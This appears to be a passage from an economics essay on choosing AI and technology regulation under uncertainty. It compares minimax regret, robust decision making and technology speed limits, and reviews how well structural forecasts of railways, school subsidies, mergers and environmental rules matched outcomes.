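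In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) also accounted for the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern over discount rates. They combined the six models with seven rates, from 1 to 7 percent, and compared doing nothing with the best policy for each of the 42 combinations. They repeated the comparison for nine settings of the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The minimax-regret policy was based on a 2 percent rate in all nine settings and kept warming below 2°C in seven of them.

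In the central setting, the selected policy has a largest regret of 0.27. With the same climate model, a 1 percent discount rate raises this to 0.51, and a 7 percent rate raises it to 5.1. Doing nothing has a largest regret of 44. Cutting emissions too little causes so much regret because, if the true rate is 1 percent, damage in the distant future still counts for a great deal.

But the result also depends on the lowest rate on the list. If we remove 1 percent, the regrets that DeCanio and colleagues report for the central setting imply a policy based on 3 percent instead of 2. They included 1 percent as a stand-in for zero, at which their model has no solution.

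DeCanio and colleagues hope that people with different values could accept minimax regret as a compromise, because it limits how badly the policy can do by anyone's standards. But a group could shift the compromise in its favour by adopting a more extreme position.

### Who writes the list

The AI example has the same weakness. If the highest possible value of k is 3.58, minimax regret selects strict liability if the lowest is below about 0.66 and the mandate if the lowest is above that. A government that uses minimax regret to avoid disputes over probabilities may therefore still have to argue about which values of k to include.

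Evidence can settle some of that argument. At a k of 0.11, the mandate's regret is more than 500, which would outweigh every other consideration. But a k of 0.11 implies an 89 percent chance of an accident each year under present law. Two years without an accident would therefore be a good reason to drop that value, although ruling out a k of 0.5 would take decades.

Minimax regret also depends on which policies the government considers. Suppose it is choosing between mandates of 7 and 10, with k again 0.5, 1 or 2. The largest regret is 4.7 for the mandate of 7 and 3.0 for the mandate of 10, so the rule selects 10. Adding the mandate of 4 as an option raises the largest regret of the mandate of 10 to 5.9, because the mandate of 4 would be much cheaper if k were 2. The largest regret of the mandate of 7 is still 4.7, so the rule now selects 7.

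The mandate of 4 has a maximum regret of 36.4 and would never be chosen, yet adding it changes the choice between the other two. An official who wanted the mandate of 7 could exploit this. Choosing by expected cost or worst-case cost avoids the problem because each policy's score depends only on its own costs.

Some regret rankings are less fragile. In the table above, no additional policy could put the mandate of 4 ahead of strict liability. The mandate's largest regret would always be at least 23.0, and strict liability's regret could exceed that only at a k of 0.5, where the mandate's regret would be even higher.

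### Distrusting one's own model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a version of worst-case choice for policymakers who have a favourite model but don't fully trust it. They surround that approximate model with a "cloud" of statistically close alternatives, then choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome across them. The policymaker needs a reasonable central model and a limit on how wrong it could be, but not probabilities for the alternatives. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes how Hansen and Sargent applied this method to monetary policy.

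A simplified version works for the AI example. Suppose the government's best guess is the earlier set of probabilities, which narrowly favoured the mandate. These give a 10 percent chance that k is 0.5 and a 45 percent chance of each of the other two values. Suppose also that up to five percentage points of probability could be assigned to the wrong values of k. In the worst case for both policies, those five points move from a k of 2 to a k of 0.5, which raises the expected cost to 13.0 for the mandate and 12.7 for strict liability. A government that distrusts its probabilities even this much should choose strict liability.

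In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts start with a proposed policy and run the model under many combinations of assumptions to find the ones in which the policy fails. They describe those conditions in plain terms, revise the policy, and test it again. They need to define failure and set a range for each assumption, but they don't need to agree on probabilities.

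Suppose the government considers a social cost above 15 a failure. Strict liability fails if k is below about 0.88, and the mandate of 4 fails if k is below about 0.81, so the mandate is safer. Raising the mandate to 7 lowers its failure point to about 0.53. If the government could tolerate a cost of 30, strict liability would be safer than the mandate of 4, because it would fail only below about 0.42, compared with about 0.61 for the mandate.

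*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* describes a related exercise that tested nine climate policy regimes under 600 combinations of four uncertain quantities, using two targets: stable emissions and no more than 2°C of warming. The best policy changed markedly across the combinations, depending most on how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how easily sustainable energy can replace fossil fuels. Researchers can use a result like this to decide which two quantities to study first, but a government can't use it to choose a regime.

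### What a grid of parameters leaves out

The model in the example leaves out ways a company could avoid the law, so a modeller could try every value of k without discovering how they affect the choice of policy. Suppose the company responds to strict liability by moving its riskiest work to a subsidiary that can pay only 10. Its expected liability is then no higher than it is today, so it goes back to spending 1 on care. If k is 0.5, the social cost is 201, and strict liability has a regret of about 152 compared with a mandate that also covers the subsidiary. Minimax regret would now select the mandate.

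Comparing several models helps only if at least one of them contains the missing mechanism. *Low carbon energy RD portfolios that are robust* (2022) reports that Gillingham and colleagues varied population, productivity and the climate's sensitivity in several climate-economy models. For most outputs, the results differed more within each model than between models. Parameters may matter more than the choice of model, or the models may share the same omissions. Manski and colleagues point out that teams building climate models influence one another and sometimes share code.

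Dominitz and Manski propose adding a case to the list, which stands for everything the modeller has failed to think of. They also give each case a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, instead of classing it as either possible or impossible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. The government multiplies each regret by the degree of membership of its case, then chooses the policy whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

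In the AI example, suppose the three original cases have full membership and the government fears that strict liability could fail in an unforeseen way, costing up to 152 more than the mandate. The mandate becomes the better choice if this extra case's degree of membership is above about 0.15. The government still has to choose that degree and set an upper limit on the damage from a failure it hasn't imagined. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that people may find it difficult to choose degrees of membership, and they plan to study whether decision makers find the approach useful.

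They also apply the criticism to Manski's own work. They write that the two climate studies were too optimistic if warming could exceed the forecasts of every existing model.

### A speed limit for a risky technology

Economists can also look for a type of rule that works well whatever a company learns. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a company that privately learns about the dangers of its technology as it develops it. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how quickly. A fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the regulator the best guaranteed result.

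A small example shows why a limit can be safer than a tax. Suppose the next stage of development gives society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous. The company gets the full gain but bears a loss of only 2. If the chance of danger is 20 percent, society expects to lose 1.2 and the company expects to gain 0.4.

A tax of 0.5 would stop the company if it learned nothing more. But if it runs some tests, finds no problems, and lowers its estimate of the danger to 16 percent, it expects to gain 0.52 before tax. It then pays the tax and goes ahead, although society still expects to lose 0.76. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and they show that under many taxes it can make the regulator's worst case arbitrarily bad. In this example, a tax of 0.75 would solve the problem, but unlike a hard limit, it would require the regulator to know how much of the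 loss the company would bear.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, which combines the assumptions that separated Gans's model from Acemoglu and Lensman's. In this model, the best guarantee comes from a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. If the company stops earlier, it has usually seen a reason for caution that the regulator would share, because the company is more eager to scale up than the regulator is. Among the rules that give the best guarantee, this cap is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

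The hard limit that provides this guarantee stops the company in the small example even if it discovers that its technology is certainly safe, and society then loses the gain of 1. Allowing the regulator to learn reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it, since the company may know more than the regulator.

The proofs also assume that the regulator and the company start with the same estimate of the danger, that the regulator knows society's gains and losses, and that the company obeys the cap. The result is therefore a good argument for a particular kind of rule, but a government would still need an estimate of the danger to set the cap.

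### Certainty and the need for an answer

*Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026) criticises "incredible certitude", Manski's term for firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and neither side admits much doubt. Manski gives the example of two American reports from 2025. In July, the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists who thought warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. In September, the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger. The second report barely mentioned the first, and Manski complains that neither used a formal framework to weigh the costs and benefits of different policies.

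The two modellers who fitted the AI example to the same accounts but gave opposite advice would be in a similar duel.

People usually reply that governments can't act on a range of possibilities. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* observes that policymakers want "direct answers to simple questions". Manski reports that climate modellers combine their forecasts into one partly because they believe policymakers need a single forecast.

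This reply is a good objection to a report that only lists possible outcomes. It is a weaker objection to Manski's position, because all of the decision rules above produce one recommendation from several possible values. They require a judgement about probabilities, the list of cases or an acceptable cost, but a single calibrated forecast also requires a judgement and makes it harder to see. In the AI example, an adviser could tell a minister to choose strict liability if the chance that k is as low as 0.5 is about 14 percent or more. That is a direct answer, and the minister would know to ask the engineers how likely such a low value is.

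## Structural predictions tested against experiments and mergers

Nobody can say how often calibrated economic models are right about AI catastrophes, but economists have compared the predictions of structural models with what happened after a new railway opened, after a school subsidy began, and after more than a hundred mergers.

### What makes a test fair

In a fair test, the modeller fixes the prediction before seeing the outcome. Economists often try several versions of a model and keep the one that fits their data best, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence for the model. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin make this point in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2002). The next best test is to hold back some data, fit the model to the rest, and check whether it predicts the part held back. This is weaker than a forecast published in advance because the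 modeller may already know roughly what happened.

A useful test is also one that a bad model would probably fail. Todd and Wolpin's model predicted that 97.1 percent of children aged 6 to 11 in some poor Mexican villages would attend school if their families received a subsidy. The actual figure was between 98 and 99 percent. But almost all children of that age attended without the subsidy, so a model that was badly wrong about the subsidy's effect could have predicted attendance just as accurately.

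It is useful to compare a structural model's forecast with a rival's. Todd and Wolpin cite a study of a company that offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A structural model predicted the workers' response better than a purely statistical model did. In another study, of young men's careers, the structural model predicted white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse.

Rankings are harder to test than single predictions because nobody observes the results of policies a government rejects. Suppose a model predicts a social cost of 7 for one policy and 4 for another. The government adopts the second, and its social cost turns out to be 4.5. That prediction was close, but the ranking may still be wrong, because the rejected policy might have cost only 3.

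A company's behaviour under the chosen policy is sometimes enough to show that the choice was a mistake. In the earlier example, if the government adopted strict liability and the AI company spent only $2.2 billion on care, the model would imply that the $4 billion mandate was better. But under the mandate, the company would spend $4 billion however effective care was, so its spending would provide no evidence about whether strict liability would have been better.

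An experiment can compare policies directly by giving different groups different rules. Even then, it tests only the rules that somebody tries.

### Forecasting a new railway

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART. Planners usually forecast traffic with gravity models, which assume that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. These models were little help in predicting demand for a new kind of transport.

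The economist Daniel McFadden modelled the choices of individual commuters instead. He used their choices between cars and buses to estimate how much they disliked each minute of walking, waiting and riding, and each dollar of cost. He could then predict how many would choose a train with a given fare and journey time.

According to McFadden's account in Access Magazine (2002), the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of journeys to work. McFadden forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

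But the 6.3 percent figure was probably not fixed in advance. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, describes a model from the same Berkeley research programme, based on the choices of 771 commuters before BART was available. It predicted a BART share of 12.3 percent, which is closer to the official forecast than to the actual share. Most of the error came from overestimating how many people would walk to a station. To test the model's other predictions, Train removed the option of walking to BART from the model and the four people who had chosen it from the data.

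| Journey to work | Original prediction | Actual | Prediction without walking to BART | Actual without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The last two columns match all eight figures in McFadden's published comparison, so the famous forecast seems to come from a version of the model that the researchers made after seeing the outcome and that left out the worst error. McFadden may also have made an earlier forecast that was nearly as good. Melvin Webber, a Berkeley colleague, recalls in his introduction to the article in Access Magazine that McFadden projected about half of BART's own figure before the trains ran.

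The sample was too small to show a match to within a tenth of a percentage point. Train's percentages imply that it contained 635 commuters, 43 of whom used BART. With so few riders, BART's share in the sample could easily differ from its true share by two percentage points.

Train investigated several causes of the original error. The model assumed that adding a new option would leave the relative popularity of the existing ones unchanged, although a new train service might attract more bus passengers than drivers. But two models without this assumption still overpredicted the total use of public transport by 22 and 35 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original. A more important cause was that something about walking to BART, but not to a bus, put people off. The researchers couldn't have learned this from data collected before BART opened. They had also underestimated the walk to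 bus stops, because they took the walking times from a plan for 1980 that included more bus lines.

The original model predicted that almost twice as many commuters would walk to BART stations as go by car. In the sample, about eight times as many went by car as walked. A planner who used the prediction to choose between building car parks and improving footpaths could easily have chosen wrongly. McFadden acknowledges in Access Magazine that the project overestimated people's willingness to walk and was partly "right for the wrong reasons".

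The official forecasts were still worse. BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. Webber adds that few later forecasts for other American rail systems came close, even though McFadden's methods were freely available. Dawid (2017), in *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?*, reports that planners expected 16,500 weekday riders at BART's new Millbrae station, which had only 7,000 fourteen years after it opened. McFadden blames the original official forecast partly on "boosterism". A government that wants a particular answer about AI could misuse a model in the same way.

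### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997, Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. To measure its effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to a control group. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data from the control villages and pre-payment data from the other villages, then predicted attendance under the subsidy. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), uses the same test.

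None of the families in these data had received a subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin inferred how they would respond to one from children's wages, which a family gives up when it sends a child to school instead of work. Wages varied with factors such as the distance to a city, and they used the model to estimate how parents responded to these differences. A payment for attending school offsets some of the lost wages, so the same estimates can predict its effect. This assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso that their child earns.

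Among children aged 12 to 15, predicted attendance was 74.9 percent for girls and 77.1 percent for boys, within a percentage point of the actual 74.4 and 76.3 percent. But most of these children would have attended without the subsidy, so the increase in attendance is a better test.

For girls, the experiment showed an increase of 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on how it is calculated. The model predicted 10.1 points from the data on the subsidised villages and slightly less than 7.9 from the data on the control villages. It predicted a similar increase for boys, but the measured increase was smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land, which gave them a sample of a few hundred children. In the full sample, boys responded about as much as girls, so the difference in their sample may have been partly due to chance.

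The model did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment didn't measure the subsidy's effect on this small group precisely.

Todd and Wolpin also used the model to rank policies that Mexico hadn't tried. They predicted that the original subsidy would add 0.54 years of schooling over a whole childhood. Paying nothing for the early grades and 43 percent more from sixth grade onwards would cost the same and add about 0.14 years more for girls and 0.11 more for boys. A large bonus for finishing ninth grade would cost about 50 percent more than the original subsidy and add less schooling. An income of 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance requirement would have only a fifth of the original subsidy's effect at roughly ten times the cost.

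The experiment supports some parts of this ranking more than others. In the model, the original subsidy is about fifty times as cost-effective as the unconditional income, so errors like those in the test wouldn't reverse their order. The advantage of moving money to the higher grades is only about 25 percent and depends on how older pupils respond. The model overestimated attendance for some of those pupils, so the experiment supports this recommendation much less. A trial that randomly assigned villages to the two payment schedules could test it directly.

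### How merger simulation works

Merger simulation is a more routine use of structural models in regulation. Competition authorities use it to estimate how much prices would rise if two rivals merged. Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, describe three steps. Economists first estimate demand, including how many customers switch to a rival when a price rises. They then assume how firms compete and infer the costs that would explain current prices. Finally, they recalculate prices as if one company owned both firms.

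The demand figures may come from outside studies instead of a full dataset. *Merger Simulation with Nested Logit Demand* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2013) shows how to calibrate them to profit margins and to how strongly sales respond to prices.

Suppose two firms each sell one product at $60. Each sells 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If a firm raises its price by $1, it loses two sales, one of which goes to the rival. Economists usually assume that each firm sets the price that maximises its own profit, given the other's price. A price of $60 then implies that each unit costs $40 to make.

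After a merger, the owner no longer minds losing a customer from one product to the other. If both products have the same price, p, each sells 100 − p units, so the owner maximises (p − 40) × (100 − p) and charges $70. The model predicts a price increase of about 17 percent.

But perhaps the firms were already colluding. A price of $60 would then imply a unit cost of $20, and a merger would leave the price unchanged. Demand and current prices are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which prediction is right. The forecast also depends on cost savings from the merger. If the firms were competing at a unit cost of $40 and the merger cut it to $20, the price would still stay at $60.

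### What happened after the mergers

In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) simulated five American airline mergers from the 1980s and found that the standard method generally did not forecast prices accurately. Using information from after the mergers, Peters concluded that much of the error came from firms competing differently than the model assumed. In an earlier draft, which covered six mergers, Peters was more favourable to the method, finding that the change of ownership accounted for a large part of the price changes and that changes in costs or in how firms competed accounted for most of the rest.

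Chiang and colleagues studied the later merger of American Airlines and US Airways, which regulators approved in 2013. On routes where the number of competitors fell from three to two, prices rose by 2.92 percent relative to routes the merger didn't affect. The standard model predicted an average increase of 6.66 percent and a median increase of 1.45 percent. The average was higher than the median because the model predicted increases of up to 40 percent on a few routes where the third airline was tiny and the merger would create a near-monopoly.

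Chiang and colleagues then replaced the usual assumption about competition with a neural network that learned from past data how prices vary with market conditions. This reduced the average prediction to 2.16 percent and the average squared error in prices by more than 80 percent. They made these predictions years after the merger, so they were not strictly forecasts. The merger's conditions, which included giving up take-off and landing slots at several airports, may also have affected prices.

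The assumption about competition can matter more than any single parameter. Chiang and colleagues also created artificial markets in which each firm gave its rivals' profits three-quarters as much weight as its own. The average squared error was 15.19 under the usual assumption, 1.55 when all the firms were assumed to act as a single monopoly, and 0.24 with the neural network.

Simulation did better in a Swedish merger of painkiller producers. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2016) reports that the merging firms raised their prices by 40 percent. Depending on the version, the model predicted this correctly or was moderately too low. This is a fairer test than most because the simulation began during the official investigation of the merger. A 2013 draft gave a predicted increase of up to 34 percent, compared with an actual increase of 42 percent, or 35 percent relative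 to rivals. The two firms were the only competitors in the largest part of the market, so the merger left many customers without a close alternative.

The model was less accurate about individual firms. It predicted that the smaller merging firm would raise its prices more than the larger one, but both raised them by about the same percentage. It also underestimated how much rivals would raise theirs, in some cases by more than 10 percent. Björnerstedt and Verboven noted in 2012 that one rival lost market share as a result. Weaker competition after the merger could explain the rivals' price increases, but so could higher costs across the industry. The model would still have given a regulator the right warning about the merger as a whole.

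### Ranking 101 mergers

A few case studies can't show how accurate merger simulation usually is, partly because researchers tend to choose unusual mergers. Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008), in *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, chose five mergers that looked especially likely to harm consumers, and four raised some prices. By contrast, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, found average price changes of between −0.6 and 1.0 percent after mergers in American consumer packaged goods. The effects varied widely, so a regulator mainly needs to find the few mergers that would raise prices a lot.

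Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, compared simulated and actual price changes for 101 completed mergers in the same sector. The simulations usually predicted larger price increases than occurred. But they identified mergers with large price changes better than simpler methods did, including the rules of thumb that regulators apply to market structure.

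This is the best evidence here that a model can be wrong about amounts and still be useful for ranking. Suppose a simulation predicts price increases of 2, 6 and 12 percent for three mergers, and the true increases are 1, 3 and 6 percent. The simulation ranks the mergers correctly, but a regulator who relied on it to block every merger that would raise prices by more than 5 percent would wrongly block the second. A regulator who knew that past predictions had been twice the true increases could correct for this.

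In the 2023 study, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated that American regulators act as if their threshold for challenging a merger were an expected price increase of about 4.8 to 6.3 percent. If the same threshold applied to airlines, the standard model's average prediction for the merger of American Airlines and US Airways would have justified a challenge, but the actual price increase would not have.

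The 101 mergers also can't show how well simulation works for mergers that regulators block. Officials who approve a merger despite a high predicted price increase may know of cost savings that the model leaves out. The predictions could then be too high for completed mergers even if they were right on average for all proposed ones. For example, *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) uses a model based on 2006 data to study four mergers. Airlines later completed three of them, but United and US Airways never merged, so nobody can check the prediction for that merger.

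Sorting mergers by their effects is also easier than ranking different policies for the same market. All 101 mergers involved the same kind of change, and the regulator faced the same basic choice each time. Strict liability and a cap on AI hazard are different kinds of change, so the model could exaggerate the benefits of one much more than those of the other.

### Testing models of AI policy

The more successful predictions concerned behaviour similar to what people already did. Commuters had chosen between cars and buses, Mexican parents had weighed their children's schooling against the wages the children could earn, and producers had set prices for years. The researchers also had detailed data and could check their predictions within a few years.

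Some AI policies come close to meeting these conditions. If a government slightly increased liability for common errors such as bad medical advice, a modeller could predict the changes in prices, safety spending and number of complaints, then check the predictions within a year or two. Different states or countries might adopt different rules, which could then be compared. If there were enough companies, a regulator could also randomly vary how often it inspects them.

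Policies meant to prevent a catastrophe are much harder to test, because there are only a few leading AI companies to compare and no repeated outcomes to check. Chiang and colleagues warn that their data-driven method may be unsuitable when a merger would create a market very different from any in the past, and suggest relying more on theory then. The same warning applies to a cap on AI hazard, which no government has tried.

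Governments can still test parts of these models. A regulator that set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research could compare how long the rule delayed stronger AI systems with the delay Gan's model predicts. A match wouldn't be evidence that the rule had reduced the risk, because the predicted delay doesn't depend on how productive safety research is. The regulator could also ask outside researchers to check whether the extra safety work made particular failures easier to detect or prevent.

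Modellers could make such tests much fairer by publishing their predictions before a rule takes effect, including predictions for the options the government rejected. If another country later adopted one of those options, researchers could check that prediction too. Modellers should record predictions for separate parts of the model as well as the total, since the BART model's total looked accurate only after Train had removed its largest error. Compliance costs are among the easier parts to check, because companies pay them whether or not the rule prevents any harm.

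## Forecasts for technology rules compared with results

An AI safety mandate would resemble a pollution limit more than a merger. Since 1981, US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules in advance, and researchers have later compared some of the cost estimates with what firms spent. Agencies usually based these estimates on engineers' figures for particular equipment, not on structural models, so the comparisons mainly test how well anyone can predict the response to a technology rule.

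### Why rules cost less than expected

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The advance estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. An earlier version covering 25 rules, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), generally counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it.

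Some of the savings came from innovation. A 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, cost industry only 20 to 25 percent of the predicted amount. A new production process that reduced workers' exposure reached the market within a year. In another case, farmers adapted to a limit on a chemical in cattle and destroyed three animals, though regulators had expected them to have to destroy at least 17,000.

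Other rules cost less than forecast because they had less effect than expected. Industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. For cotton dust, the agency had overestimated how many workers the rule would affect, which is an error in the baseline (the forecast of what would happen without the rule).

Harrington and colleagues give a hypothetical example that helps separate these explanations. A rule requires each of 100 plants to cut its emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The predicted cost is $20 million for a daily cut of 7,500 units, or about $2,700 a unit. If innovation halves the cost per plant, the total falls to $10 million and each unit costs about $1,300. If half the plants ignore the rule, the total also falls to $10 million, but the emissions cut is halved too, so each unit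 still costs about $2,700. The forecast overstates the total cost by the same amount in both cases, but the rule is better value than predicted only in the first.

The two main federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, underestimated the unit costs of their rules about as often as they overestimated them. But agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits or road tolls, probably because firms that can choose how to comply find methods that regulators haven't thought of.

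This exception can reverse a ranking of policies by cost. Suppose an agency expects a mandate to cost $90 million and a permit scheme $95 million. If the first forecast is right and the second is 25 percent too high, the permit scheme actually costs $76 million and is the cheaper option.

Agencies also have reasons to estimate costs on the high side. Many laws require them to identify a technology that firms could use to comply, and firms will use it only if they find nothing cheaper, so its cost is closer to a maximum than to a best guess. Estimates that are much too high are also less likely to be corrected, because nobody has as strong a reason to complain about them as an industry has to complain about estimates that are much too low.

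### Predicting what firms will do

Later reviews give less support to the idea that agencies usually overestimate costs. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. They could compare estimated and actual total costs for only three rules. The EPA probably overestimated costs for two and was about right on the third, at least for its early years. Its unit cost estimates were probably too high for four rules and too low for at least two. Fraas and colleagues could not tell whether the EPA generally overestimates or underestimates costs.

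The clearest finding is that, for ten of the 13 rules, firms complied in a substantially different way from the one the EPA expected. The EPA thought most car factories would install equipment to capture paint fumes, but those researchers surveyed mostly switched to different paint. It also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a cleaner standard over ten years, but they rebuilt only 6 percent of the engines, possibly because they put off the work to avoid the cost.

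Expecting innovation can also be a mistake. The EPA's forecast for a 2010 renewable fuel rule relied on large supplies of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which never arrived at commercial scale. A modeller who assumes that safety research will become more productive as AI improves takes a similar risk.

An accurate total can also hide large errors in its parts. A forecast for water rules in Ontario was accurate overall, but its estimates for the nine industries varied widely in accuracy.

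### The price of a ton of sulphur dioxide

The best-studied case is the American market for permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress created it in 1990 to cut power plants' emissions to about half their 1980 level. Each permit allowed one ton of emissions, and plants could sell permits or save them for later. The limits applied to the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and to nearly all fossil-fuel power plants from 2000.

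In theory, the permit price should equal the cost of removing one more ton of sulfur dioxide. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) reports that in 1990 the EPA expected this cost to be $579 to $760 in the long run. Permits sold for around $100 in 1997. The two figures are not directly comparable because the EPA's forecast was for the stricter second phase, but discounting the forecast from 2010 to 1997 at 5 percent a year still gives a price of about $310 to $400.

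A more detailed 1993 forecast by the electricity industry's research institute put the price of sulfur dioxide allowances in the first phase at $273. The average price in 1995 and 1996 was $105. In *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, Montero and Ellerman (1998) built a model of the market and corrected the forecast's assumptions, which gave a price of $106.

About 60 percent of the difference, or $100 a ton, came from cheap low-sulphur coal. The largest source of this coal is the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, far from most of the power plants that needed it. Congress loosened federal control of rail freight rates in 1976 and 1980. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the cost of shipping this coal to the Midwest had fallen by more than half by 1993. Many plants switched to it because it was cheaper, and their emissions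 fell before the permit market opened.

Another 27 percent, or about $45, came from investments that firms could not reverse. Some utilities expected permits to be expensive, so they installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust. When permits turned out to be cheap, the utilities had already paid for the scrubbers and kept running them. They therefore needed fewer permits, so the high forecasts helped to lower the price further.

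The remaining $20 or so came from more intensive use of plants with scrubbers and from plants that joined the programme voluntarily.

### Whether trading was still the better policy

The main alternative to trading was a uniform standard that limited every plant to the same emissions per unit of fuel energy. Carlson and colleagues estimated each policy's annual cost by 2010, then changed the assumptions about coal prices and technology.

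| Assumptions | Cost of removing one more ton | Uniform standard | Ideal trading | Saving from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 coal prices, improving technology | $291 | $1.82 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 1995 coal prices and technology | $436 | $2.23 billion | $1.51 billion | $0.72 billion |
| 1989 coal prices and technology | $560 | $2.67 billion | $1.90 billion | $0.77 billion |

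The cost of removing one more ton almost doubles between the first row and the last, but the saving from trading hardly changes. Cheap coal made both policies cheaper by a similar amount. A modeller in 1989 could therefore have badly misjudged the permit price and still correctly predicted which policy would be cheaper.

But the ranking in this table partly follows from its assumptions, because "ideal trading" means the cheapest possible way to meet the emissions cap. How close the actual market came to that ideal matters more.

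The US sulfur dioxide permit market was probably slightly more expensive at first than a uniform standard would have been. Carlson and colleagues estimate that utilities spent $280 million more than the minimum in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996, while ideal trading would have saved only about $250 million a year over a uniform standard in that phase. Some state regulators had made it easier for utilities to recover the cost of scrubbers than the cost of permits, and utilities were still learning to use the market.

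Trading had become the cheaper option by 2002. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) modelled 761 coal-fired generating units and found that trading cost $200 million less that year than a uniform standard with the same total emissions. They consider this saving a lower bound, partly because plants were using up saved permits and the final cap had not yet taken full effect. The estimate is far below the $784 million saving that Carlson and colleagues had predicted for the long run.

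Trading therefore remained preferable even though the price forecasts failed, but its measured advantage was smaller and it started poorly. The preference also depends on which mandate we compare trading with. Carlson and colleagues put the long-run saving at almost $1.6 billion a year compared with forcing plants to install scrubbers. In every comparison, researchers had to model the rejected policy.

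Costs to the industry are only part of social cost. Trading moved emissions from thinly populated western areas to the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been if every plant had kept to its own permits. They warn against subtracting this damage from the $200 million saving, because the two figures cover different plants and compare trading with different alternatives. Compared with the uniform standard, trading reduced health damage slightly, by $170 million.

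The forecasts of benefits were much further off than the forecasts of costs. In some 1990 studies, the forecast benefits were about equal to the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason, because the programme was meant to protect forests and lakes, but more than 95 percent of its benefits came from cleaner air and longer lives.

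This error affected the choice of cap, but not the choice between trading and a uniform standard with the same total emissions. Congress had no credible estimates of the benefits of different caps, so it chose one partly by looking for the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. Benefits more than 50 times the costs suggest that a stricter cap would have been better. The law didn't let the EPA tighten the cap, and attempts to do so by other means helped push the permit price above $1,200 in 2005. The market collapsed after a court rejected the new rules, and permits sold for 56 cents in 2012.

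The permit market had an advantage that an AI hazard cap would lack, because monitors in the chimneys measured each plant's emissions continuously.

### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a closer match for AI rules in some ways, because it applies to digital products that firms can change or withdraw in response. The European Commission proposed the regulation in 2012 and predicted that replacing differing national laws with a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs.

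Later studies found large costs elsewhere. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. It used a structural model to estimate that the value consumers get from apps would fall by about a third in the long run. Most of that loss comes from apps that nobody created, since it is hard to know in advance which new apps will become popular.

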